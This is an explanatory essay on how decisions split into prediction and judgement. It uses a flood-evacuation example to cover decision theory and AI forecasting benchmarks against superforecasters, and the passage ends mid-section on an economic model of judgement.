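# Prediction and judgement: which parts of a decision can stay with people when AI forecasts better

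## What prediction and judgement are

A town deciding whether to evacuate because of a possible flood needs an estimate of how likely the flood is, and a view of how bad it would be to evacuate needlessly or to stay and be flooded. The estimate is a prediction, which uses known information to estimate something unknown, usually as a probability. It is also a forecast, because the flood lies in the future. Judgement is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth and what the town should do about them. This distinction is an old one in decision theory, and it now matters in practice because AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. Many writers argue that machines may take over prediction while judgement stays human, but whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "judgement".

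Suppose the town lies on a river bend behind an ageing levee. At nine in the evening, a hydrologist at the regional forecast office calls the town's emergency manager, warns her that the river may top the levee before dawn, and gives a probability. The manager needs more than that probability to decide what to do. Moving the residents of the nursing home on the lowest street at night is dangerous in itself. An unnecessary evacuation will make people slower to leave next time, but if everyone stays and the river tops the levee, some of them will drown in bed. Somebody has to weigh these outcomes against each other. Somebody also has to order the evacuation, and in this town only the mayor can legally do that, however certain the hydrologist is of a flood. Afterwards, whatever the river did, somebody has to face the residents and explain the decision.

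So the town needs a forecast, a view of what each outcome is worth, a person with the right to give the order and a person with the duty to answer for it. In real floods, these often come from different people. PBS's *Texas officials face scrutiny over lack of evacuation orders before deadly flooding* reports that forecasters issued an urgent warning at 4:03 a.m. of possible catastrophic damage and a severe threat to life. Local officials, facing scrutiny over evacuation, defended their prediction, saying they had not expected so intense a downpour. Jonathan Porter, chief meteorologist at the private forecasting company AccuWeather, spoke about the duty to act on a warning. He thought that evacuations could have reduced the risk of deaths, and that governments should act on flash flood warnings whatever rainfall the forecasts show.

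### The decision rule

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, defines the first two of the town's needs exactly. It lists the actions the decider can take, the states the world might be in, and the consequence of each action in each state, and for the town this list is short.

| | The river tops the levee | The river stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| Order an evacuation | Homes flood, but most people are elsewhere | A dangerous and costly night for nothing, and less trust in the next warning |
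| Wait | People drown | An ordinary night |

The standard rule, as *Decision problems* explains it, is to weigh the desirability of each consequence by the probability of its state and to pick the action with the greatest total. In symbols, choose the action x that maximises

Σₛ p(s) · u(x, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(x, s) is the payoff, the value to the decider of taking action x when s is the true state. Σₛ means a sum over all the states. Evacuating does not affect the river, so p is the same in both rows of the table.

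Prediction supplies p, and judgement supplies u. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use "judgment" in this narrow sense, to mean the effort of working out what the payoffs are, and they assume that only people can do it. A decision needs both inputs. A perfect forecast makes the choice easy only because nearly everyone already agrees on how to rank the two entries in each column. When the forecast is uncertain, the mayor also needs to know how much worse a drowning is than a needless evacuation, which a river gauge can't measure.

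### Reading belief and worth from choices

Much of twentieth-century decision theory tried to infer p and u from what a person prefers or chooses. The alternative is to ask people directly, but their answers may have little to do with how they act.

In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a way to measure a person's values and beliefs from her preferences. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* outlines the method. Ramsey starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to her in itself, and which she thinks as likely to be true as false. The fall of a coin will usually do. Suppose she would rather have a holiday than a book. If she does not care whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely, since otherwise she would want the holiday on the likelier side.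 Ramsey then uses the coin to measure value. If she is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a coin toss between the holiday and the book, the bicycle lies exactly halfway between them in value, and further tosses give a finer scale. Finally, he uses this scale to measure belief. Suppose the holiday is worth 1 and the book 0, and she is offered the holiday if the river floods and the book if it does not. If she would swap this offer for something worth 0.3 and for nothing less, her degree of belief in the flood is 0.3.

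Leonard Savage, an American statistician, started with belief instead. In an example from *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), a person is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. Savage offers him a dollar if he correctly guesses that a particular egg is good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If the person chooses the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. The promised replacements remove any interest he has in the eggs themselves, so his choice depends only on the dollar and his belief.

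Savage needed rules of consistency to get from single bets to a whole theory. The best known is the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman is considering a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant to its value. If he would buy knowing the Republican would win, and would also buy knowing the Democrat would win, he should buy without knowing who will win. From the formal version of this principle and several other postulates, Savage proved that a consistent person's preferences fit the rule above, with one probability function and one scale of worth (apart from the choice of its zero and unit). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cautions that the theorem's p and u are numbers that fit the preferences and need not be what the person actually believes and desires.

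Both methods avoid a harder problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whichever state comes about. Ramsey's holiday must be worth the same to the woman whether or not there is a flood.

Suppose two residents, Anna and Ben, are betting on whether their town will flood. Anna puts the chance of a flood at one in two, but money would be worth only half as much to her after one, because the shops and her house would be gone. Ben puts the chance at one in three, and money is worth the same to him either way. A dollar paid only if the town stays dry is worth 1/2 to Anna, and a dollar paid only if it floods is worth 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. For Ben, the values are 2/3 and 1/3. Both value the first dollar at exactly twice the second, so they will accept and refuse the same bets, and someone who sees only their bets cannot tell that they disagree about the chance of a flood.

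Savage knew of this difficulty and answered it with an example. A man going to a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. He prefers the bathing suit, but would change his mind if he learned that the picnic was nowhere near water, so the value of the suit seems to depend on the state of the world. Savage replied that owning the suit should not be called a consequence. The real consequences are a swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, and their value does not change with the venue. He made it a postulate that the value of a consequence does not depend on the state.

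The mathematician Robert Aumann sent Savage a harder case, which *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli, 2015) develops at length. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she might reasonably want his opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist offers to find it out by letting him bet. Suppose he thinks the odds are even. If she lives, a sum of money x will be worth x to him, but if she dies he will become cautious and it will be worth only √x. He is offered a prize of 100 for betting correctly on one of two events: the failure of the operation, or another event that has one chance in ten and can happen only if she lives. The bet on failure is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5 to him and the other is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. If the prize is 9 instead, the bets are worth 1/2 × √9 = 1.5 and 1/10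 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on failure. His choice changes with the size of the prize, although his beliefs stay the same. In another of Baccelli's versions, Smith would renounce worldly goods if his wife died. Money would then be a burden to him, so he would rather bet on an impossible event than on the operation failing.

Savage's remedy would be to describe the consequences more finely, as "a hundred dollars and a living wife" and "a hundred dollars as a widower". But his theory also needs bets that attach any consequence to any state, and nobody can offer Smith the life of a widower if his wife survives. A different remedy goes back to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises their result, gives the person a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose outcomes each combine a state and a prize. With both sets,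 one can recover a subjective probability. But Smith then has to rank lotteries that no one could ever run for him, and Baccelli argues that every complete solution similarly requires preferences that extend beyond choices.

The division between p and u is thus clear by definition, but observers can't reliably infer it from behaviour. This is less of a problem in the flood town when the probability comes from an outside source. If the mayor accepts the forecast office's figure and still waits, residents can infer something about how she weighs a needless evacuation against a death. They can't if she privately doubts the figure, because many combinations of belief and value could explain her decision. The same problem arises in any attempt, by an economist or a machine, to infer what people care about from what they do.

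### Three meanings of one word

Outside decision theory "judgement" is a looser word, and people who agree that it will remain human may be agreeing about different things.

Forecasters use "judgement" to mean a skill. Judgemental forecasting is forecasting by informed opinion instead of a fixed statistical model, and *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone who forecasts for a living, uses the term in this way. In 2020 the Psych of Tech Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* reported the view of Philip Tetlock and Paul Schoemaker that people predict better than machines when a situation is novel and data are scarce, and that machines do better in the opposite conditions. This kind of judgement is prediction, since it supplies the probability p, and machines have been catching up with people at it. The essay *The AI superforecasters are here* claims that machines have already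 overtaken superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, though part of its evidence is traders' own accounts of their profits.

Agrawal and colleagues use "judgement" to mean valuation, the u in the formula. A third use refers to the act of deciding, when a person settles the matter and commits to it. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had something like this in mind in 1976, but he called it "choosing". Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his view as being that "deciding" is a computational activity that can be programmed, while "choosing" comes from judgement and is what makes us human.

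The claim "humans will keep judgement" can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose a town's river engineer has spent thirty years guessing what an ungauged creek is about to do from the colour of the water and the state of the fields. The town council buys a system that forecasts the creek better than she can. The council then votes on how many needless evacuations it would accept to avoid one missed flood, and has the supplier set the system to send an evacuation order to every phone once the probability of a flood passes the matching level. If judgement means forecasting skill or the act of deciding on the night, people no longer have it. If it means valuation, they have kept it, because the council weighed needless evacuations against missed floods in advance and turned the result into a rule.

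In a slightly different arrangement, the supplier chooses the level at the factory and nobody on the council looks at it. When the level is passed, the mayor must press a button before any message goes out, and she always does. People still decide, at least on paper, but a firm that may never have seen the river has weighed a drowning against a wasted night.

### Four functions and two questions

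Those who expect judgement to stay human tend to have one or more of four functions in mind.

Authorising an objective means committing a person or organisation to an aim, with the right to do so. The town council does this when it resolves that the warning system should aim for the fewest possible deaths. A consultant could propose the same aim but could not authorise it, because a consultant has no right to commit the council.

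Accepting a tradeoff means agreeing to bear one kind of loss for another kind of gain. The town, for example, might accept needless evacuations in exchange for fewer drownings. Working out how many needless evacuations it would take to prevent each drowning is a separate task, which an analyst can do even for people who would refuse the tradeoff.

Owning the consequences of a decision has two parts, answerability and liability, which often occur together. Someone is answerable if others can ask them to justify the decision and they must respond. Someone is liable if they must pay or suffer a penalty for harm, whether or not they were at fault. An insurer, for example, can be liable for flood damage without having to justify a decision to anyone.

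Defining the good means deciding what counts as a better or worse outcome, and for whom. It comes before evaluation, which means assessing a case against a criterion that someone has already chosen. The town defines the good when it decides whether to count only deaths or also the distress of people it moves against their will, and it evaluates when it then counts the deaths.

These can easily fall to different people, or to nobody. Suppose the council sets the aim of fewest deaths, and an engineer at the supplier makes the tradeoff by choosing the level at which the alarm sounds. Two years later the alarm sounds, the river does not flood, and three residents of the nursing home die on the buses. The mayor, who took office after all this was arranged, has to answer for the result. At the public meeting, a daughter says that her mother had wanted to stay in her own room whatever the river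 did. Nobody had been responsible for the question of the good, and nobody had considered whether a wish like her mother's should count.

The formula also covers only some of the functions. Defining the good determines what goes into u, and accepting a tradeoff determines how much weight each thing gets. Authorising and owning are not in the formula. Someone could know p and u perfectly and still not know who may act on them or who must answer afterwards, so showing that a machine can or cannot estimate u would leave those two questions open.

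For each function, we can ask whether people can keep it and whether they should. The first is a question of fact, about what machines will be able to do and whether institutions will keep a function with people when handing it over is cheaper or works better. The second is a question of what is right or wise. Weizenbaum was unusually firm in separating the two. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but objects that they "ought not be given such tasks". People may also be able to keep a function that they should hand over. A town can keep an elected gatekeeper in charge of its floodgates, but if more people drown under his control than would with an automatic gate, that is a strong reason to stop.

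Much current writing fails to separate the claim that people should keep judgement from the claim that they will, or moves between them without notice. Juliette Kayyem, who studies crisis management, is careful to say in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that she *wants* to rely on prediction up to the point of decision and on human judgement and responsibility from there. The security technologist Bruce Schneier goes further and makes both claims. *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier, 2025) begins with the roles that "should remain exclusively human" and ends with the forecast that "the fundamental value judgments will likely remain our domain". Schneier separates decisions based on facts, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from decisions based on judgement, such as what the proper immigration policy is. He expects the best AI eventually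 to beat both people and teams of people and machines at the first kind, as happened in chess, but thinks the second kind has no single right answer.

Schneier's examples are well chosen, but the line he draws more often separates parts of the same decision than one decision from another. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, but deciding whether to operate on a frail patient when the scan leaves a one-in-three chance of cancer also requires a value judgement. Immigration policy depends on values, but also on many predictions about wages, housing and who will come. The lack of a single right answer also doesn't explain why such questions would stay with people. A reader, Keith Douglas, asked under the essay whether Schneier meant that people are better at these questions or that their difficulty calls for caution, and what should happen when somebody claims that a system is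 better at some ethical or political matter. Douglas pointed out that people once thought grandmaster chess was beyond machines too. Schneier's closing sentence is itself a prediction, qualified by "likely", and an argument that people ought to make the value judgements is not evidence that they will.

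## How well AI systems forecast, and what the scores measure

By the end of 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that have clear answers and resolve within a few months. As recently as mid-2025, professional forecasters were beating them easily. No direct comparison has yet shown AI systems beating a team of professionals on the same questions, so the claim that AI forecasts better than people goes slightly beyond the evidence.

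### Scoring a forecast

If a hydrologist gives a flood a 70% chance and the river stays low, that alone does not prove her wrong. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions, often with the Brier score. For each question, this is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The hydrologist scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the flood comes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

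Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the chance of a flood is p and the hydrologist states q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term disappears only when q equals p, so she does best by stating what she really thinks. She cannot change the first term. Even a forecaster who knew the chance was exactly 70% would score 0.21 on average, because the outcome would still be uncertain. Forecasters call this remainder irreducible error.

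Brier scores are hard to read because they are based on squared errors, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, convert them into a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8 and a language model with no special tuning a little over 61. He considers 68.9 much better than guessing but much worse than perfect foresight. Someone would get that score by putting 68.9% on everything that then happened and 31.1% on everything that didn't.

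A score also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score well by predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, so a fair comparison must either use the same questions for everyone or correct for their difficulty.

### How a language model forecasts

A language model can make a forecast from a prompt and some news. The forecasting platform Metaculus has published the prompt for its own simple bots. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and supplies the question, the rules for resolving it and a summary of recent news. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

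The strongest systems are programs built around one or more such models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one of the best, from the startup Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for current information on each and discards what is stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

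These systems can do in minutes what takes a person days. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls that one, built by the startup Preseen, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He works with Preseen, but he is an experienced forecaster and wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Developers also have an advantage that no human forecaster can match, because they can give a system only the information available before a past event, see how it would have done, change the instructions and run it again.

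Scott Alexander, who wrote *The AI superforecasters are here*, asked a system from another startup, FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of these forecasts was well judged.

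### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test, uses two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events in the news.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system performed best. It was just behind the superforecasters overall but ahead of them on market questions, a first for any AI. The overall shortfall had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a shortfall at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support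 for parity. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the institute claims only that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

The superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions. The institute corrects for difficulty but admits that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *The copier line*, an analysis of the market scores, found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their difficulty-adjusted score had not changed, because the scale's reference point had shifted. So Harford's 68.9 and 68.8 can be compared with each other, but not safely with figures from another month.

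Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July claim on several grounds. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check. One is that the 2024 baseline came from individuals who mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. It cites randomised evidence that teams do better. This is a fair point about what the best people can do, but the baseline is stronger than it sounds. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out, it is the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

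Good Judgment also objects to the mix of questions. Market questions are supposed to test judgement about unusual events, but the institute's own examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls such cases dataset questions "in market clothing", since sports and climate records provide much of the answer. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there may be no useful record.

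The most serious objection to these scores is that AI systems may be copying the market price. ForecastBench shows its AI entrants the current price, and the forecasts of one early model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A system that only repeats the crowd's forecast has predicted very little itself. To test for this, *The copier line* calculates that pure copying would score 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored lower. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above the copying score, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 above it. Neither lead is statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many forecasters, but other people had singled out both forecasters in advance, and taken alone each lead is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.017 and 0.004). So Cassi's system probably adds something to the price,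 about as much as the superforecasters did, though it may still depend heavily on having the price to start from.

Early leads on the benchmark are also somewhat unreliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary table, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that three of them had fallen below by April as more questions resolved. Because new systems keep arriving, some will score above the superforecasters by chance.

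### A head-to-head and an open tournament

Metaculus's FutureEval avoids the stale baseline by having ten of its professional forecasters and a large field of bots answer the same questions in the same months. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot makes the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the two. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Scores are on Metaculus's own scale, not the Brier Index.

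| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been nearly five points better, or the bots more than two. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie, but either way the 2025 gap has almost disappeared.

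The Metaculus Cup seems to be a clearer victory for machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the summer 2026 Cup, the first to do so, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for about $2,000. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

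The two results are compatible because the Cup measures something else. Anyone can enter, so the field need not contain the best human forecasters. Points go to those whose forecasts are closest for longest, which favours entrants who answer every question and keep their forecasts up to date. Bots do this easily, while many people answer a few questions and then stop. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots finished 33rd in the spring Cup against 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

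Luck affects a winner's place more than a team's average, particularly when a Cup has only about fifty questions. The Cup also ranks individuals, whereas the main FutureEval result compares teams, and bots gain from being combined. In the spring, the best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, but teams of two to ten bots trailed by only about 2. Adding weaker bots undoes the benefit. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. When forecasters were ranked individually that season, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville, whose company competes in the Cup, likens such results to exhibition matches. FutureEval is better evidence of how the best people compare with AI, and it suggests that the two are nearly equal.

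### When the data are thin

FutureEval does not fully resolve Good Judgment's complaint about the questions. Warren Hatch, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" and that people will keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing. The spring results slightly support his view. The bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers and lost to them on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But there were only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones, and Metaculus puts little weight on the difference.

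Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test as further evidence. The test compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions by an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI did no better or worse than the market, whose prices it relied on heavily. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters held at 100%, while the market stood in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence of greater skill. A correct forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 Brier points, while an incorrect forecast of 100% incurs a penalty of a full point. Establishing whether the superforecasters had more insight or were just bolder would take many more decisions than the Federal Reserve makes in a year or two.

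De Neufville's view has shifted in the opposite direction. He still thinks that models generally have worse judgement than people, because they lack the feel for how things go that comes from living. But he now suspects that human forecasters often use this feel in place of analysis that they don't have time to do and a machine does. If so, the data on some "sparse data" questions are sparse only for people. The data on a few questions must be sparse for everyone, but the benchmarks contain too few of these to show whether people or models forecast them better.

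### Is there room above the best people?

Whether AI will outperform people by a clear margin depends on how much of the remaining error can be removed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think very little of it can be. *The AI superforecasters are here* quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They contrast this with chess, where human limits leave a machine plenty of room to improve. In terms of the formula above, they believe that good forecasters have already made (q − p)² small, and that most of the remaining error is p(1 − p).

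Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, makes a similar case. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings, which suggests that extra skill soon stops improving forecasts. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, points out that sports leagues deliberately keep results unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to level the teams. The markets improved on a 50% guess by about 0.04 Brier points on the sports questions, while the professionals improve on it by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical.

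That shows that world politics is more predictable than sport, but not that anyone can predict it much better than the professionals do. Alexander's comparison of human forecasters is more relevant. On a rough scale where the average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100, he puts professionals at 35 and the best team, under ideal conditions, at 40 to 50. If a team can beat the professionals by that much, the professionals were not at the limit. His guesses at a ceiling for AI, 56 by one analogy and 65 by another, are much more speculative. He puts the probability that AI will end up far above top humans at about 70%.

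The limit also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who has read every local newspaper before an election faces less uncertainty than someone who has read only the national polls, so a machine could reduce its minimum error by reading more. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this by giving their human teams tools, but their prediction could still fail even if they are right that chance matters a great deal.

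Parity between AI and human forecasters is consistent with both views, so the 2026 results cannot settle the matter. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by the middle of 2027, and Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would fail if bots did much better than a trained team with ordinary software on a set of purely geopolitical questions large enough to rule out luck. If the bots caught up with the team and stayed level for several seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right. But human forecasters already use AI for research, and as they rely on it more, a "human" team becomes a less independent standard.

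### What accuracy does not test

The organisers of all these competitions choose the questions, so the scores don't measure skill at deciding what to ask. A town that asks only whether the river will top the levee may get an excellent forecast and still flood because its storm drains back up. Wording matters too. Halving the number of colds is different from halving the number of people who catch one, and a forecaster can answer either question without knowing which the client cares about. De Neufville adds that a single probability is often little help to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. Harford thinks people gain something from working through a forecast themselves that they lose when they buy one.

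Long-range forecasting by AI is almost untested. The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, while a town planning a new levee needs river forecasts that cover decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better over periods of years, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and machine forecasters have also both underestimated AI progress year after year, perhaps because they start from past rates, which fails when the rate is changing.

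The most important distinction for decisions is between conditional and causal forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event occurs, while a causal forecast predicts what would happen if somebody made that event occur. The flood town could ignore the difference because evacuating people does not affect the river, but people making decisions usually want to know what their actions will change.

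In *The AI superforecasters are here*, Alexander gives the example of Democrats who want to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be the stronger candidate for president. A forecaster gives the party a 90% chance of victory if it nominates Ocasio-Cortez and 50% if it nominates Newsom. These forecasts could make her look like the stronger candidate even if she isn't, because the party might nominate a socialist only in an economic crisis, when voters would be turning against the Republicans anyway. The following invented numbers produce those two forecasts.

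| | Chance of a crisis, given the nomination | Chance of winning in a crisis | Chance of winning without one | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocasio-Cortez | 95% | 93% | 33% | 90% |
| Newsom | 10% | 95% | 45% | 50% |

Newsom is more likely to win than Ocasio-Cortez whether or not there is a crisis, so the party should nominate him if it wants to win. The 90% forecast for Ocasio-Cortez is a correct conditional forecast, but it reflects the conditions under which the party would choose her. To compare the candidates, the party has to hold the chance of a crisis fixed. If that chance is 50%, Newsom wins 70% of the time and Ocasio-Cortez wins 63%.

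Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over even to conditional ones. About a year before Alexander wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of the time on conditional questions and found them significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. For causal questions, a system could in principle apply the table's method on a larger scale, making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and then changing only the action. At least one company tries this, but no study has measured how well it works.

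Causal forecasts are hard to score because the party nominates only one candidate, and nobody sees how the other would have done. The institute's researchers are trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on as often as they like. They can then compare a causal forecast with what the change did. Elections and floods are much harder to forecast than Freeciv, but the game may at least show how much accuracy a system loses when it has to forecast what an action would cause rather than what will happen.

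## The economic case that cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes the other worth more, as petrol is worth more to someone with a car, and substitutes if it makes the other worth less. The economic case for human judgement is that it complements machine prediction, so the ability to work out what matters becomes more valuable as forecasts become cheaper and more accurate. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have made this case in several papers since 2018. Their mathematics supports it for some kinds of judgement under some conditions, but applying the result to human work also requires assuming that machines cannot judge.

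### Finding out the payoffs

Decision theory usually takes the payoffs as given, but Agrawal and colleagues ask how a decider comes to know them. Their opening example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card transaction. The bank approves the transaction if it knows it is legitimate and refuses if it knows it is fraudulent. When the bank is unsure, it also needs judgement, which means working out the payoffs, such as how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much it loses by paying a thief.

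The example shows what judgement is, but in it, contrary to the wider argument, better prediction makes judgement less valuable. The bank already knows which action is better in each case, and needs the sizes of the losses only because it can't tell which case it faces. A perfect fraud detector would remove that need. The formal model deals with harder decisions, in which someone could know exactly what was going to happen and still not know what to do.

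Suppose the flood town must either repair its ageing levee or clear its lowest street to make a meadow where the river can spread. The coming decades may be wet or dry. Even if the council knew which, it would not know whether residents would come to love the meadow or regret losing the street. The model represents such a choice with a few symbols, shown here with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
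|---|---|---|
| S | Payoff from the safe action (repairing the levee), the same in every state | 6 |
| R | Payoff from the risky action (the meadow) if it turns out well | 10 |
| r | Payoff from the risky action if it turns out badly | 0 |
| v | Chance that the risky action would turn out well in a given state, before anyone has thought it through | 0.5 |
| μ | Probability of state 1 (wet decades) | 0.55 |

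The chance v describes the council's uncertainty about its own payoffs, not about the weather. The model treats the wet and dry cases as independent.

With neither prediction nor judgement, the meadow is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average, so the council repairs the levee and gets 6. A perfect weather forecast alone doesn't change this, because the meadow is worth 5 on average whether the future is wet or dry.

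Now suppose that judgement is free and instant but there is no forecast. The council has one chance in four of finding that the meadow would turn out well in both kinds of weather, in which case it builds the meadow and gets 10. A meadow that would turn out well only in wet decades is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, which is less than the 6 from repairing the levee. The council therefore repairs the levee the other three times in four, and its average payoff is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. If the council also has a perfect forecast, the meadow only needs to suit the weather that is coming. That happens half the time, so the average rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

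| | No judgement | Free judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 6 | 7 |
| Perfect prediction | 6 | 8 |

Judgement alone adds 1, a forecast alone adds nothing, and the two together add 2. Each input makes the other worth more, so in this example they are complements.

### When judgement takes time

Real councils hold hearings and commission surveys, and may still not know what residents want. Agrawal and colleagues capture this with λ, the chance that one period of judgement reveals the payoff in one state, and δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives a period later. Suppose a period is a year and δ is 0.9. The council gets its answer at once with probability λ, after a year with probability (1 − λ)λ, and so on. Discounting each possibility for the delay and adding them up gives the effective quality of judgement:

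λ̂ = λ + (1 − λ)λδ + (1 − λ)²λδ² + … = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

With a perfect forecast, judging is worth 8λ̂ and repairing the levee straight away is worth 6, so judgement is worth using only if λ̂ exceeds 6/8, or 0.75. If λ is 0.5, λ̂ is 0.91 and the council should judge. If λ is 0.1, λ̂ is only 0.53, so the council would do better to repair the levee straight away, and the perfect forecast would be useless to it as well.

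Without a forecast, the council has two sensible ways to judge. It can consider only the wet case, which is more likely, and then act. If the meadow would do well in the wet, it is worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.75. If not, the council takes 6. This plan is therefore worth 6.875λ̂. Alternatively, if the wet case comes out well, the council can also consider the dry case before acting. This plan is worth 4λ̂² + 3λ̂, where the squared term reflects the second delay. The next table uses whichever plan is best at each speed, including not judging at all.

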